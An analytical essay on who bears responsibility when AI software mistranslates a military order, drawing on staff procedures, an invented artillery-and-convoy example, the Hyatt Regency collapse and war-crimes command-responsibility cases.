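# Who Is Accountable When an AI Mistranslates a Military Order That Several Officers Reviewed

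## How an AI-translated order reaches a signature

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare orders and pass them on. AI software turns a commander's spoken guidance into a written order in the army's standard format, translates military text between the languages of allies, and converts plain speech into instructions for drones. In each case the AI turns what a person said or wrote (the original order) into a new version (the translated order), and other people or machines act on it. Sometimes the translated order means something different from the original. If people die as a result, those who might be blamed include the commander who signed the order, the officers who reviewed it, the people who built or approved the software, the military organisation and the State. Some writers argue that in certain cases nobody can fairly be blamed.

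Accountability here means having to explain one's actions and bear the consequences. To catch bad orders, headquarters have several officers check each one before the commander signs it. Each officer normally makes a partial review, a check of one part or aspect of the order. Staff procedures do not clearly assign anyone the separate task of a comparison check, which is reading the translated order against the original to see whether the meaning is the same.

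### Orders, staffs and signatures

A commander uses an operation order to direct subordinate units to carry out a mission. The order can be a few spoken sentences or a document with dozens of attachments. The U.S. publication *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) sets out a typical written form, which follows a NATO standard. The basic order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and communications. The execution paragraph matters most here. It contains the commander's intent (the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants), a summary of how the operation will run, each unit's tasks and, last, the "coordinating instructions", which are details that two or more units share, including the times or conditions for carrying out the plan.

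Lettered annexes follow the basic order. Annex B covers intelligence, annex C covers operations and has appendices on fire support and the rules of engagement, and annex Q covers medical services. An instruction to hold artillery fire while ambulances cross a bridge concerns both gunners and medics, so it belongs in the coordinating instructions. The details of the gunnery and the ambulances' journey would be in separate attachments, probably written by different authors.

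The chief of staff, who runs the headquarters for the commander, sets the format and deadlines and assigns the annexes to sections of the staff. In the American system, according to ARSOF History's *The General Staff System*, a senior officer heads each section, specialists such as a fire support coordinator work alongside the sections, and a military lawyer belongs to the commander's personal staff. Lawyers vet the finished text, and *A Judge Advocate's Guide to Operational Planning* includes a call for them to help staffs form the plan as well.

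Marine planners then check the draft in two ways. In "orders reconciliation" they check that the basic text and the attachments are complete and agree with one another on dates, unit locations and tasks. They may do this together in one room, each comparing the displayed order with their own annex, or the lead planner may circulate the documents and collect comments. In the "orders crosswalk" they compare the draft with the orders of higher, neighbouring and subordinate commanders. Planners use both checks to find disagreements between documents. Reconciliation also compares the commander's intent with the rest of the plan, which comes close to a comparison check. But by then the intent is itself a written paragraph of the draft, and where AI drafted the order from a transcript, the software may have worded that paragraph too.

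The commander's signature is the last step. The commander should review and sign the basic order but need not sign every annex, and nobody else may approve any part of the order without delegated authority. Once the order is approved, responsibility for the plan begins to pass from the people who wrote it to the people who will carry it out. *7-41 Signature*, a Marine Corps University lesson for officers learning the process, warns that commanders commonly sign before the staff has found and corrected the discrepancies. Time pressure helps explain this. The U.S. Marine Corps' fastest planning process should have forces ready to act within six hours of receiving a task, and its sample timetable allows ninety minutes of that for writing, reconciling, cross-checking and approving the order.

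Commanders have one more chance to catch a mistake in the "confirmation brief", when subordinate commanders explain their task back to the commander who set it. The brief is a good check on whether a subordinate has misread the order. It is a weaker check on the order itself, because a subordinate who correctly understands a mistaken text will repeat the mistake, and the commander has to notice it while listening.

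### Where AI now enters

The fullest public account of AI in this process comes from three captains on the staff of the US Army's 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, they described a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer talked through a complex defensive operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details and a transcription tool recorded the discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had produced a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. The staff completed three full orders during the exercise, each in about twenty-three hours, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage. The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and sent their battalions a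 preliminary order within an hour of receiving the division's.

They did not let the AI determine the commander's intent, authorise fires, accept risk or sign anything. Its drafts still contained serious mistakes, including wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to control movement), plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order, and time-and-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains write that any of these could have led to soldiers firing on their own side or to units missing each other at a critical moment. The section chiefs caught the mistakes because they refused to treat the AI's text as already checked. The captains want future users to appoint named validators for each type of document.

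This evidence is valuable because the captains used the tools and are candid about the failures, although they favour adoption. But they give no count of errors, and their list cannot include any that the staff missed. A specialist can spot some of the listed errors, such as a wrong unit designation or a reversed phase line, from the draft and the map. Only the invented control measures clearly required someone to go back to the source, and the clue there was a name that nobody recognised. A sentence that gets every detail right but changes the meaning of the original would be harder to find.

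The captains also defend the technology by claiming that the AI preserved what the planners had said and only put it into the required format. They point out, fairly, that human staffs lose the commander's meaning every day too. But the staff can usually ask human drafters why they changed a sentence. When software makes the change, nobody in the room made that choice, and perhaps nobody knows there was a choice to make.

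Translation between languages is further along as a general service, though there is less public evidence of its use on orders. DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* reports that the Pentagon's AI office has given LILT a contract to supply translation across the American military. The company's press release lists uses from reading foreign technical documents to supporting exercises with partners and "direct action missions", a term for short raids and strikes. At an army school that teaches officers from Latin America and the Caribbean in Spanish, LILT's software helped staff translate a year-long course in a few weeks, a job that used to take a year. The school's commandant, Colonel Eldridge Singleton, expects such tools to reach "coalition combat outposts".

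The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* is sceptical of the same trend. It reports that NATO introduced AI translation between English and French on a limited basis in September 2023, with other languages to follow. Human correction can take as many as three changes per sentence, which the essay considers too slow for a military campaign. In one of its examples, a tool translating "landing" from English into Arabic has to add meaning, because Arabic has one word for the landing of an aircraft and another for the landing of a boat. The essay argues for hiring more military linguists, and its error figures come from general tests of translation and speech recognition. Neither it nor DefenseScoop describes AI translating a live operation order, so the error rate for such translations remains unknown.

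In the third use, an order can go from translation to action without passing through human staff. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that can turn a commander's spoken or written intent into "machine execution", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose office for autonomous warfare is a co-sponsor, wants operators to give commands in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A careless translation can lose a constraint. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes a sample command that tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so the software must handle conditions as well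 as times and places. It must also cope with jammed communications and show operators what they can still control, "preventing false assumptions of control".

OpenAI has partnered with two of the competing companies. Its technology would translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the drones, integrating weapons or targeting, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Despite these limits, a mistranslation can change when, or on what condition, a weapon fires. The Pentagon said on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the contest results on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

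### The bridge order

The following example is invented. Nobody has reported an incident like it, and its details are chosen to isolate one kind of mistake.

A brigade is planning a night operation near a bridge that enemy supply trucks use. A friendly medical convoy has to cross it first. While discussing the plan, the commander says, "no fires on the bridge until the medical convoy is across". ("Fires" means artillery, rockets, air strikes and the like.) The timetable has the convoy across by 0300. An AI tool uses the transcript and the timetable to write, "fires on the bridge from 0300".

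Five officers then review the draft:

- The intelligence officer checks the location. The map reference is right, and it is the right bridge.
- The operations officer checks the time against the timetable. The convoy should be across by 0300 and the fires start at 0300, so there is no conflict.
- The fires officer checks the guns, which are in range, supplied and free at that hour.
- The legal adviser checks whether the bridge is a lawful target. Enemy supplies cross it, and it is.
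- The chief of staff checks that the order is complete, with every paragraph filled in and every annex attached.

The commander reads the basic order, sees when the convoy is due to be across the bridge, and signs. That night a vehicle breaks down and the convoy runs late. It is still on the bridge at 0300, when the guns open fire as ordered and shells hit the convoy.

Each officer reviewed part of the order correctly, but nobody compared the translation with the original. Checking the parts against each other would not have caught the error, because 0300 appeared in both the timetable and the fire plan.

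The original order forbids fire until the last vehicle leaves the bridge, whenever that happens. The translated order allows fire from 0300. If the convoy clears the bridge by 0300, the mistranslation causes no additional harm and may never be noticed. If the convoy clears it later, the translated order permits fire during a period when the commander meant to forbid it. The Fort Polk staff found timings that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes, and an error or delay of that size would be enough to cause this.

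The translation also reversed what happens if nobody reports anything. Under the original order, the guns stay quiet until someone confirms that the convoy is across, but under the translated order they fire unless someone intervenes. A broken radio would therefore delay the firing under the original order, but could get people in the convoy killed under the translated one.

A tired human officer might also have turned the condition into a time. Staffs do this, often sensibly, because units need to know when to be ready. The error gets through review because the changed sentence looks finished and each reviewer has a good reason to pass it, whether or not AI is a worse drafter than a human. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, may make the problem worse, but the error can get through without it.

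In the second version of the example, the guns belong to an ally. The commander speaks English, the AI translates the order into the ally's language, and the same change occurs in translation. Officers who read that language but did not hear the commander speak make the same five checks and find nothing wrong. The commander cannot read the translated order and signs it, relying on their reviews.

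In the first version, the commander could have caught the mistake, because the order was in a familiar language and the commander knew better than anyone what the original said. In the second, reading more carefully would not have helped. The commander could have asked for a comparison check, but that requires someone who has both texts and reads both languages, and such people are scarce. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay cites a 2016 figure of fewer than 500 people across the British armed forces with professional-level skills in a foreign language. This shortage might lead a headquarters to use the AI and also leave it unable to check the translation.

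### What it means to be accountable

The American Department of Defense already requires that humans remain accountable for the use of AI, as the captains at Fort Polk note. For the bridge order, this rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which humans must answer, or for what, partly because "accountable" can mean several things.

Criminal accountability is imposed by a court, which can imprison people. A prosecutor must normally prove both a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, so an honest mistake often isn't a crime. Disciplinary accountability stays inside the armed forces. A superior can reprimand an officer, cut their pay, reduce their rank or remove them from command, even for carelessness that no court would treat as a crime. Professional accountability affects a person's standing in their occupation. A fires officer may lose a qualification, a lawyer may face a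 licensing body, and a promotion board may quietly pass over the chief of staff.

Financial accountability is about who pays. The State might compensate the injured and the families of the dead, or the company that supplied the software might pay damages or lose a contract. Individual officers seldom pay, because they could not afford to. An organisation can be financially accountable even if none of its members did anything blameworthy, which is one reason to keep payment separate from punishment.

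Moral accountability needs no institution. It covers the blame others may reasonably place on someone, the guilt that person may reasonably feel, and the explanation they owe to those they harmed. It can also fall on people no tribunal would pursue. The operations officer in the bridge order checked the time against the timetable and got the right answer. A court would probably have little interest in that, but the convoy's survivors might still want to know why the officer never asked where the time came from.

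## The officer who signs answers for the whole order

On the simplest view, the commander who signed the bridge order must answer for all of it, including the sentence that the AI wrote and five officers approved. Military regulations already tend to support this view, and its supporters see no reason to change the rule just because software now does some of the drafting.

### What a commander cannot hand over

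The U.S. Army's *AR 600–20* (2025), the regulation on command policy, states, "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." They can delegate some of their responsibility and authority to subordinate commanders and staff officers and hold them responsible for how they use it. But they keep "the overall responsibility," so delegation only adds to the people who must answer. The fires officer answers to the commander for the guns, and the commander answers to the division for the fires officer, the guns and the convoy.

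Australian doctrine supports the same conclusion in a different way. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the doctrine's list of the five elements of command, which divides them into what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and what a commander does (make decisions and lead). The distinction is useful when a headquarters uses software, because a commander can get a great deal of help with decisions and still have all the accountability that came with the post.

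Using an AI drafter may even strengthen the case for holding the signing officer accountable. Nichols, who runs a group of AI agents at home along military lines as a hobby, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that ordering a person into a position makes that person answerable, while ordering an AI agent does not, so commanders must own every authority and every risk. A human captain who had turned "until the medical convoy is across" into "from 0300" would have had to answer for part of the error, but software cannot. Some of the captain's share may fall to the people who built or approved the tool, but only the commander was already answerable for it.

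The captains who used AI at Fort Polk gave a similar reason for keeping signatures in human hands. Their Modern War Institute article describes command responsibility as "the function for which an officer is commissioned", and so not administrative work that a machine could take over. The army applies the idea to much smaller matters too, so it would be odd to ask less of an order to fire artillery. The U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* describes a class in which students learned that nothing made with AI should leave their newsroom until someone has personally signed it off.

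By signing, the commander also adopts the text, whoever wrote it. The same rule applies to licensed engineers, who put a personal seal on finished designs, many of which are other people's work. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer reviewed an architect's plans, altered them so that the city would approve them, and then signed and sealed them. A state tribunal authorised discipline against him, but the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously reversed that decision because he had taken full responsibility for the plans by sealing them, as he was supposed to. On this reasoning, a commander does nothing wrong by using an AI's draft, but cannot later disown a sentence by saying that the AI wrote it.

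Holding the signing officer responsible also has a practical advantage, because a commander who will have to explain the shelling of a medical convoy has a reason to organise the checks properly and to send back a draft that nobody has compared with the transcript. The reviewing officers know that the commander will question them afterwards. If six people shared the responsibility equally from the start, each might expect the others to carry most of it.

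### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The closest engineering precedent is the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, on 17 July 1981. Several people had each checked part of a changed design, and one engineer had sealed it. The walkways fell onto a crowd in the lobby during a dance and killed 114 people.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) explains what went wrong. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams under the upper walkway to the beams under the lower one. Each beam rested on its own nuts, so the nuts under the upper beams held up only the upper walkway. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper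 beam and one from the upper beam to the lower. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the connection at the upper beam had to carry both, about twice the load.

The original design was like two people hanging from one rope, each with their own grip. If the lower person lets go and holds the upper person's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold two people. The changed design likewise made the upper walkway's connections hold both walkways. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) gives the building-code load on the upper rods as 40.7 kips (about 18 tonnes) each in either arrangement, so somebody who checked only that load would have found no difference.

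The original design was also unsound, because its connections had only about 60 percent of the strength that the code required. But the investigators concluded that those connections would have held the people on the walkways that evening, whose number they estimated at about 63. With the change, the walkways could barely support their own weight.

Many people handled the changed drawings. Hoke (2007), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, recounts that the fabricator found the long rods impracticable and asked by telephone to replace each with two. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in day-to-day charge, agreed on the understanding that a written request would follow, but it never came. The fabricator was short of time and passed its unfinished drawings to an outside detailer, who saw the connection drawn there and assumed someone had already designed it. A technician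 at the engineering firm reviewed the drawings without calculating the strength of the connections. Bernhardt writes that the technician did question the strength of the rod steel, but the project manager answered from memory. Duncan spot-checked some of the drawings. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings as reviewed. Jack Gillum, the "engineer of record" with legal charge of the structural design, then put his seal on the documents without having checked all the calculations himself.

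Gillum explained that he oversaw about ten engineers, each running six or seven projects. He said he could not personally check everything, an excuse many commanders would recognise. He also argued that engineers commonly left the design of steel connections to the fabricator.

Missouri's licensing board began proceedings in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a state tribunal issued 442 pages of findings, held Gillum, Duncan and their firm grossly negligent, and revoked their licences. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected their appeal in *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988). In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014), Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, sets out the reasoning. Gillum's seal made him responsible for "the entire engineering project and all documents connected therewith", including connections that somebody else designed. Even if custom moved that work to the fabricator, the statute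 left the responsibility with Gillum. His responsibility for the whole project did not excuse Duncan, the engineer below him. The court also upheld the finding that Duncan had shown conscious indifference to a professional duty that he could not delegate.

The court also tied the care an engineer owes to the harm a mistake could do. A slip that might count as inadvertence on a harmless part became gross negligence on a walkway above a crowd. A commander does not have time to read every page of an order with equal care. On the court's reasoning, the signer should read most carefully the lines that release or hold back fire near friendly troops.

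The Hyatt case is a strong precedent on who is accountable, but much weaker evidence that the rule makes people careful. The statute already made the engineer of record responsible when Gillum sealed the drawings, yet he sealed them without adequate checks, apparently because he did not think his responsibility covered the fabricator's connections. The court treated his continued refusal to accept that responsibility as misconduct in its own right. A signer who believes the reviewers carry the risk has little reason to check their work, so the practical argument works only if commanders know beforehand what they will be responsible for.

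FindLaw's *Missouri Revised Statutes § 327.411* also allows engineers to limit their responsibility by attaching a signed statement that names the documents the seal covers and disclaims the rest. Gillum attached no such statement. A US Army commander can leave an annex unsigned, but the army's regulation still makes the commander responsible for everything the command does.

### A signer who cannot read the order

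The Hyatt ruling fits the first version of the bridge order well, because nobody was better placed than that commander to see that a condition had been replaced by a time. The commander could have caught the change, although the timetable agreed with the order and catching it meant remembering one spoken sentence while reading a long document in a hurry.

The comparison with Gillum fails in the second version, where the order is in the ally's language, because the second commander could not have made the missing check personally. Gillum was a structural engineer who could have done the missing calculation himself or asked somebody in his own office to do it.

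According to Hoke, under the engineering society's guidelines at the time, engineers were to seal only documents that they had prepared or reviewed and that met accepted standards of safety. A commander who followed that rule strictly would refuse to sign the translation until someone who read both languages had compared it with the original. The court faulted Gillum for a similar reason. Rechtien observes that it concentrated on his failings as a manager, above all his failure to make sure that somebody competent reviewed the drawings. So the view still holds in the second version, but the fault is different. The commander answers for signing without having arranged a comparison, rather than for overlooking a word in a foreign language as a fluent reader would.

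Holding the commander responsible for a mistranslation is fair only if the commander could have had someone who reads both languages check the translation. Where no one in the headquarters reads both, some of the fault must lie with whoever sent the brigade to fight beside an ally and gave it translation software but no linguist. Limiting what the signature covers, as a Missouri engineer can limit a seal, would not help much. Even with a note that the English text prevails, the ally's gunners would still be working from the translation.

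### The moral crumple zone

Critics of this approach say that it finds a person to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human in a complicated automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

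One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let out cooling water. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. This misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the coverage drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and the managers who had put up with faulty equipment.

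The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, is a closer parallel to the military signer's position. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control back to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The manufacturer knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. The army's regulation on command is similar. Elish says that designers have spread the control of aircraft between people and machines, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

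More recent writers have applied her idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong medicine and a nurse who gets the blame because her job had become catching its mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) imagines a reviewer who approves three hundred of a loan-servicing agent's proposals a day. It argues that those approvals are evidence that the company designed its oversight badly, and that the company still has to answer for the result. Likewise, a signature on a translation that the signer cannot read might be better evidence against the headquarters' procedures than against the signer.

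The charge is weaker for a commander than for a nurse or a control-room operator, who has to work with the system provided. A brigade commander can usually choose the officers who validate a draft, and can tell the staff to write a sensitive paragraph by hand. Elish also accepts that crumple zones do not always form, and gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped public blame, partly because the machine gave them no sign of the malfunction and partly because investigators had found the software fault before the story reached the press.

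The first commander resembles the Air France pilots, who had the information they needed in conditions that made it hard to use. The second is more like the Therac-25 technicians, since nothing on the page could reveal the error. But the technicians had no reason to distrust their screens, whereas the second commander could not read the order's language and knew it. Elish also writes about public blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside, so her argument doesn't refute the rule that a commander answers for everything. It is still a good reason for an inquiry to look beyond the officer who signed.

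### Whether a signer can refuse

Defenders of the view can reply to Elish that pilots and operators could not choose whether to face an emergency, but a commander can decline to sign, so anyone who signs an unchecked translation has chosen to rely on it.

This seems right for the first commander, since asking the lead planner to read the fire restriction aloud against the transcript would take a few minutes. For the second, it depends on what would happen after a refusal. If there is no linguist, refusing may leave the ally's guns without orders and without producing a better translation.

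*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, though it did not involve military orders. The researchers had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six listed actions, while for others an AI had blocked all but four, two or one. In the last round, every available action led to a crash. Participants left with only one action felt less responsible for the outcome than the others, while those with two, four or six felt about equally responsible. In every group, participants rejected all the actions in fewer than one decision in thirty.

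The low rate of refusal proves little by itself. The participants were volunteers recruited online with nothing at stake, and until the final round the AI always left them a correct action, so they seldom had a good reason to refuse. But the researchers suggest that people rarely refused because refusing could not solve the problem, and the second commander faces the same difficulty. More encouragingly, participants with two options and those with six gave similar answers. One real alternative, such as a named officer who can compare the texts before the order goes out, might be enough to make signing a choice.

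The pressure to sign is still growing. Nichols reports that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached 1.5 million users in six months. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A signer can also ask for the means to check and not get them. Bernhardt notes that the Hyatt's engineer of record asked three times for a structural engineer on the building site, which might have led someone to notice the fatal connection.

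### Answerable and blameworthy

Much of this disagreement comes from treating answerability and blame as the same thing. A person is answerable because of the post they hold, and blameworthy because of something they did or failed to do. According to Faas and colleagues, to assign blame philosophers typically look for a causal contribution to the harm and enough understanding of the situation. Criminal guilt requires more, and courts have their own tests for it.

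Both commanders are answerable for the whole of the bridge order. This is no great injustice, because they chose to command. The first commander is also to some degree blameworthy, for approving a sentence that only they could have corrected. The second commander's blame depends on whether a comparison check was possible and whether they asked for one. If they asked, were told that nobody could do it, and signed because delay would have put more lives at risk, it is hard to blame them much.

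Official bodies disagreed about the Hyatt engineers along roughly these lines. A grand jury found no evidence of illegal action by the design professionals, but the state tribunal and the court found gross negligence. Hoke reports that the civil engineers' society's conduct committee wanted to expel one of the engineers, who was a member, but its board held that he had been "vicariously responsible" for the disaster without being guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct. The board thought him answerable for other people's mistakes but not seriously at fault.

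It suspended him for three years anyway. An officer who loses a command on the same basis may take little comfort from the distinction, and so may the families of the dead. The distinction matters more for what the commander has to do next. Being answerable includes giving an explanation, and "I signed it" does not explain how "until" became "from". To find out, the commander would have to go back to the transcript and the tool's output, then ask each of the five officers what they had checked.

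## Command responsibility and criminal guilt

A prosecutor investigating the bridge order would start with the same transcript, tool output and reviewers, but would have to prove far more than that the commander signed the order. With one disputed exception in 1946, judges in the leading war crimes cases have refused to convict commanders simply for being in charge. They look for a crime, then for evidence of what the commander intended, knew or had the information to find out.

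A commander can be guilty of ordering a crime, or of failing to prevent or punish one committed by subordinates. Lawyers call the second kind of guilt command responsibility.

### Ordering a crime and failing to stop one

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains both rules in the part headed *General Principles of Criminal Law*. Article 25 covers anyone who orders a crime that then happens or that someone attempts. Article 28 covers command responsibility. To convict a military commander under it, a prosecutor must show that troops committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, that this resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly, and that:

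- the troops were under the commander's effective command or authority;
- the commander "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes;
- the commander did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" available to stop or punish the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution.

Civilian superiors get a more lenient test. The prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to those crimes.

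Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it means they lacked the state of mind that the crime requires. A gunner who shells a barn honestly believing it is an ammunition store has not intended to attack a farm, so the mistake is a defence. Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges will be less likely to believe an absurd one.

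The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is an exception to this. Under it, a commander who neither intended nor knew of the crime can still be guilty if the ignorance was inexcusable. The exception applies only to the commander, so the troops who did the killing must still have committed a crime, with the state of mind that crime requires.

### Whether the shelling was a crime

A criminal case over the bridge order would probably fail for lack of intent. The commander signed an order to fire on a lawful target, a bridge that enemy supply trucks use. To be guilty of attacking the convoy, the commander must have meant to hit it or known that the shells would. But the commander expected the convoy to be across by 0300. So did the five reviewers, and so did the gunners if they knew about the convoy at all. Because of this mistake of fact, none of them had the required intent.

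Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for tolerating their subordinates' crimes, so it does not cover accidents. If nobody committed a crime, the commander is not liable under the doctrine, even if the review was careless, the signature hurried and the transcript unread.

Prosecution is also harder because the law of war crimes mainly protects civilians, medics and enemy forces who can no longer fight. It is doubtful how far it protects a force's medical column from that force's own guns. A prosecutor could start a case more easily if the convoy had carried civilian patients, but would still have to prove intent.

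National law can reach further because many military codes punish negligent killing or dereliction of duty even when no one intended the harm. Those offences better fit what went wrong at the bridge, but they carry lighter penalties and less stigma than a war crime.

### The generals' trials after 1945

The 1946 exception is the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender. His troops murdered and raped civilians on an enormous scale. He was charged only with failing to control them, not with ordering the crimes or knowing about them. An American military commission accepted that it would be absurd to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it held that a commander could be criminally liable where such crimes were widespread and he had made no effective attempt to discover and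 control them. It sentenced Yamashita to death.

The US Supreme Court ruled that commanders have a duty to take what measures they can to protect civilians and prisoners, and it let Yamashita's sentence stand without re-examining the evidence. Justices Frank Murphy and Wiley Rutledge dissented, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinions. Murphy protested that nobody had accused Yamashita of taking part in the atrocities, ordering them or even knowing of them, and that American forces had destroyed the communications he needed to control his troops. Rutledge's main objection was that the trial was unfair. The Army hanged Yamashita later that month.

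Half a century later, a United Nations court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), read the case more narrowly. The ICTY (2001) gave most weight to the crimes having been so widespread, over so many months, that Yamashita must have had reason to investigate. Even on the harsher reading, the case is very different from a single bombardment on one night. Murphy's objection is more useful here, since a commander who signs a translation they cannot read has also lost control of something through circumstances that others created.

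In February 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged the German generals who had occupied the Balkans. Field Marshal Wilhelm List had received reports that his forces were killing thousands of innocent people in reprisals. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the tribunal's ruling that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that reached his headquarters, and that he must ask for further reports if one is plainly inadequate. The tribunal sentenced List to life in prison.

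A prosecutor would stretch this rule too far by using it against the first commander in the bridge order merely because that commander's headquarters held both the transcript and the draft. List received reports of unlawful killings, whereas comparing the transcript with the draft would reveal only that a sentence had changed. The rule would matter later in the night if the convoy radioed at 0250 that it was stuck on the bridge and the message reached the operations room. The commander could not then easily plead that nobody had passed it on.

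The same judgment contains the most important protection for commanders who act on bad information. General Lothar Rendulic led an army of about three corps out of Finland and into northern Norway in late 1944, with Soviet troops behind him. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he knew little about Soviet intentions. Expecting an attack by land and sea, he removed the population of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, roads and ports. The Soviet army did not follow as far as he expected, and the tribunal accepted that the destruction could well look unnecessary in retrospect.

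The tribunal still acquitted Rendulic on that charge because it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". If he could honestly conclude from the facts he had that the destruction was urgently necessary, a mistaken conclusion was not a crime. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. He received twenty years on other charges, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

The rule suits the commanders in the bridge order well. Both had a timetable that put the convoy across by 0300 and a text that five officers had approved, so the order was reasonable on the information they had, though it proved disastrous. But the rule protects honest judgment on the available facts, and it would not help a commander who had avoided finding them out. Rendulic could not have learned much more about the enemy, while the first commander could have learned what the order said by having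 someone read out the transcript. That is a good reason to think worse of the first commander than of Rendulic, but it doesn't supply the intent that a war crime requires.

The American judges at Nuremberg returned to the subject in October 1948, in the trial of Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior German officers. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reports the tribunal's reasoning that modern war is too decentralised for a high commander to know everything that happens below, and that being in the chain of command is not itself criminal. A conviction requires "a personal dereliction", meaning that either the act is directly traceable to the commander or the commander's neglect shows a "wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence". The tribunal acquitted two defendants and convicted eleven,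 sentencing von Leeb to three years, according to Citizendium's *High Command Case (NMT)*.

The tribunal also held that a commander may assume that responsible subordinates will carry out their tasks lawfully. This is close to the opposite of the rule that the Missouri court applied to the Hyatt Regency's engineer of record. The judges at Nuremberg expected generals to rely on capable subordinates, as that engineer did. But they were deciding whether a man was a war criminal, while the Missouri court was deciding whether a man should go on practising as an engineer. A commander could easily meet the Nuremberg standard but not the Missouri one.

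A field commander who passes on an order from above has similar protection. He may presume that somebody has checked its legality unless the order is criminal on its face or he knows it is criminal. The officer who commands the ally's guns and receives the bridge order in translation is in much the same position. The tribunal was less forgiving of staff officers who turn a criminal idea into a written order, but nobody in the brigade had such an idea.

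### What gives a commander "reason to know"

The Yugoslav tribunal's statute made superiors liable if they "knew or had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes. In a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, where guards killed and abused detainees in 1992, prosecutors argued that a commander "had reason to know" if he lacked information only because he seriously neglected his duty to obtain it.

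The appeal judges rejected this in 2001. A superior is liable only if information was available that would have put him on notice of crimes. If he had the means to find out and deliberately refrained, judges may presume that he knew, but neglecting the duty to stay informed is not enough to convict him. The ICTY added that a commander who fails to set up a system for monitoring subordinates may deserve military discipline without being criminally liable, which fits the first commander's position fairly well.

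The notice can be general and need not identify a particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. The commander need not have read the information, as long as it was available to him. The ICTY maintained that this was not strict liability, meaning guilt without fault, because a prosecutor must still prove in each case that the commander knew or had reason to know.

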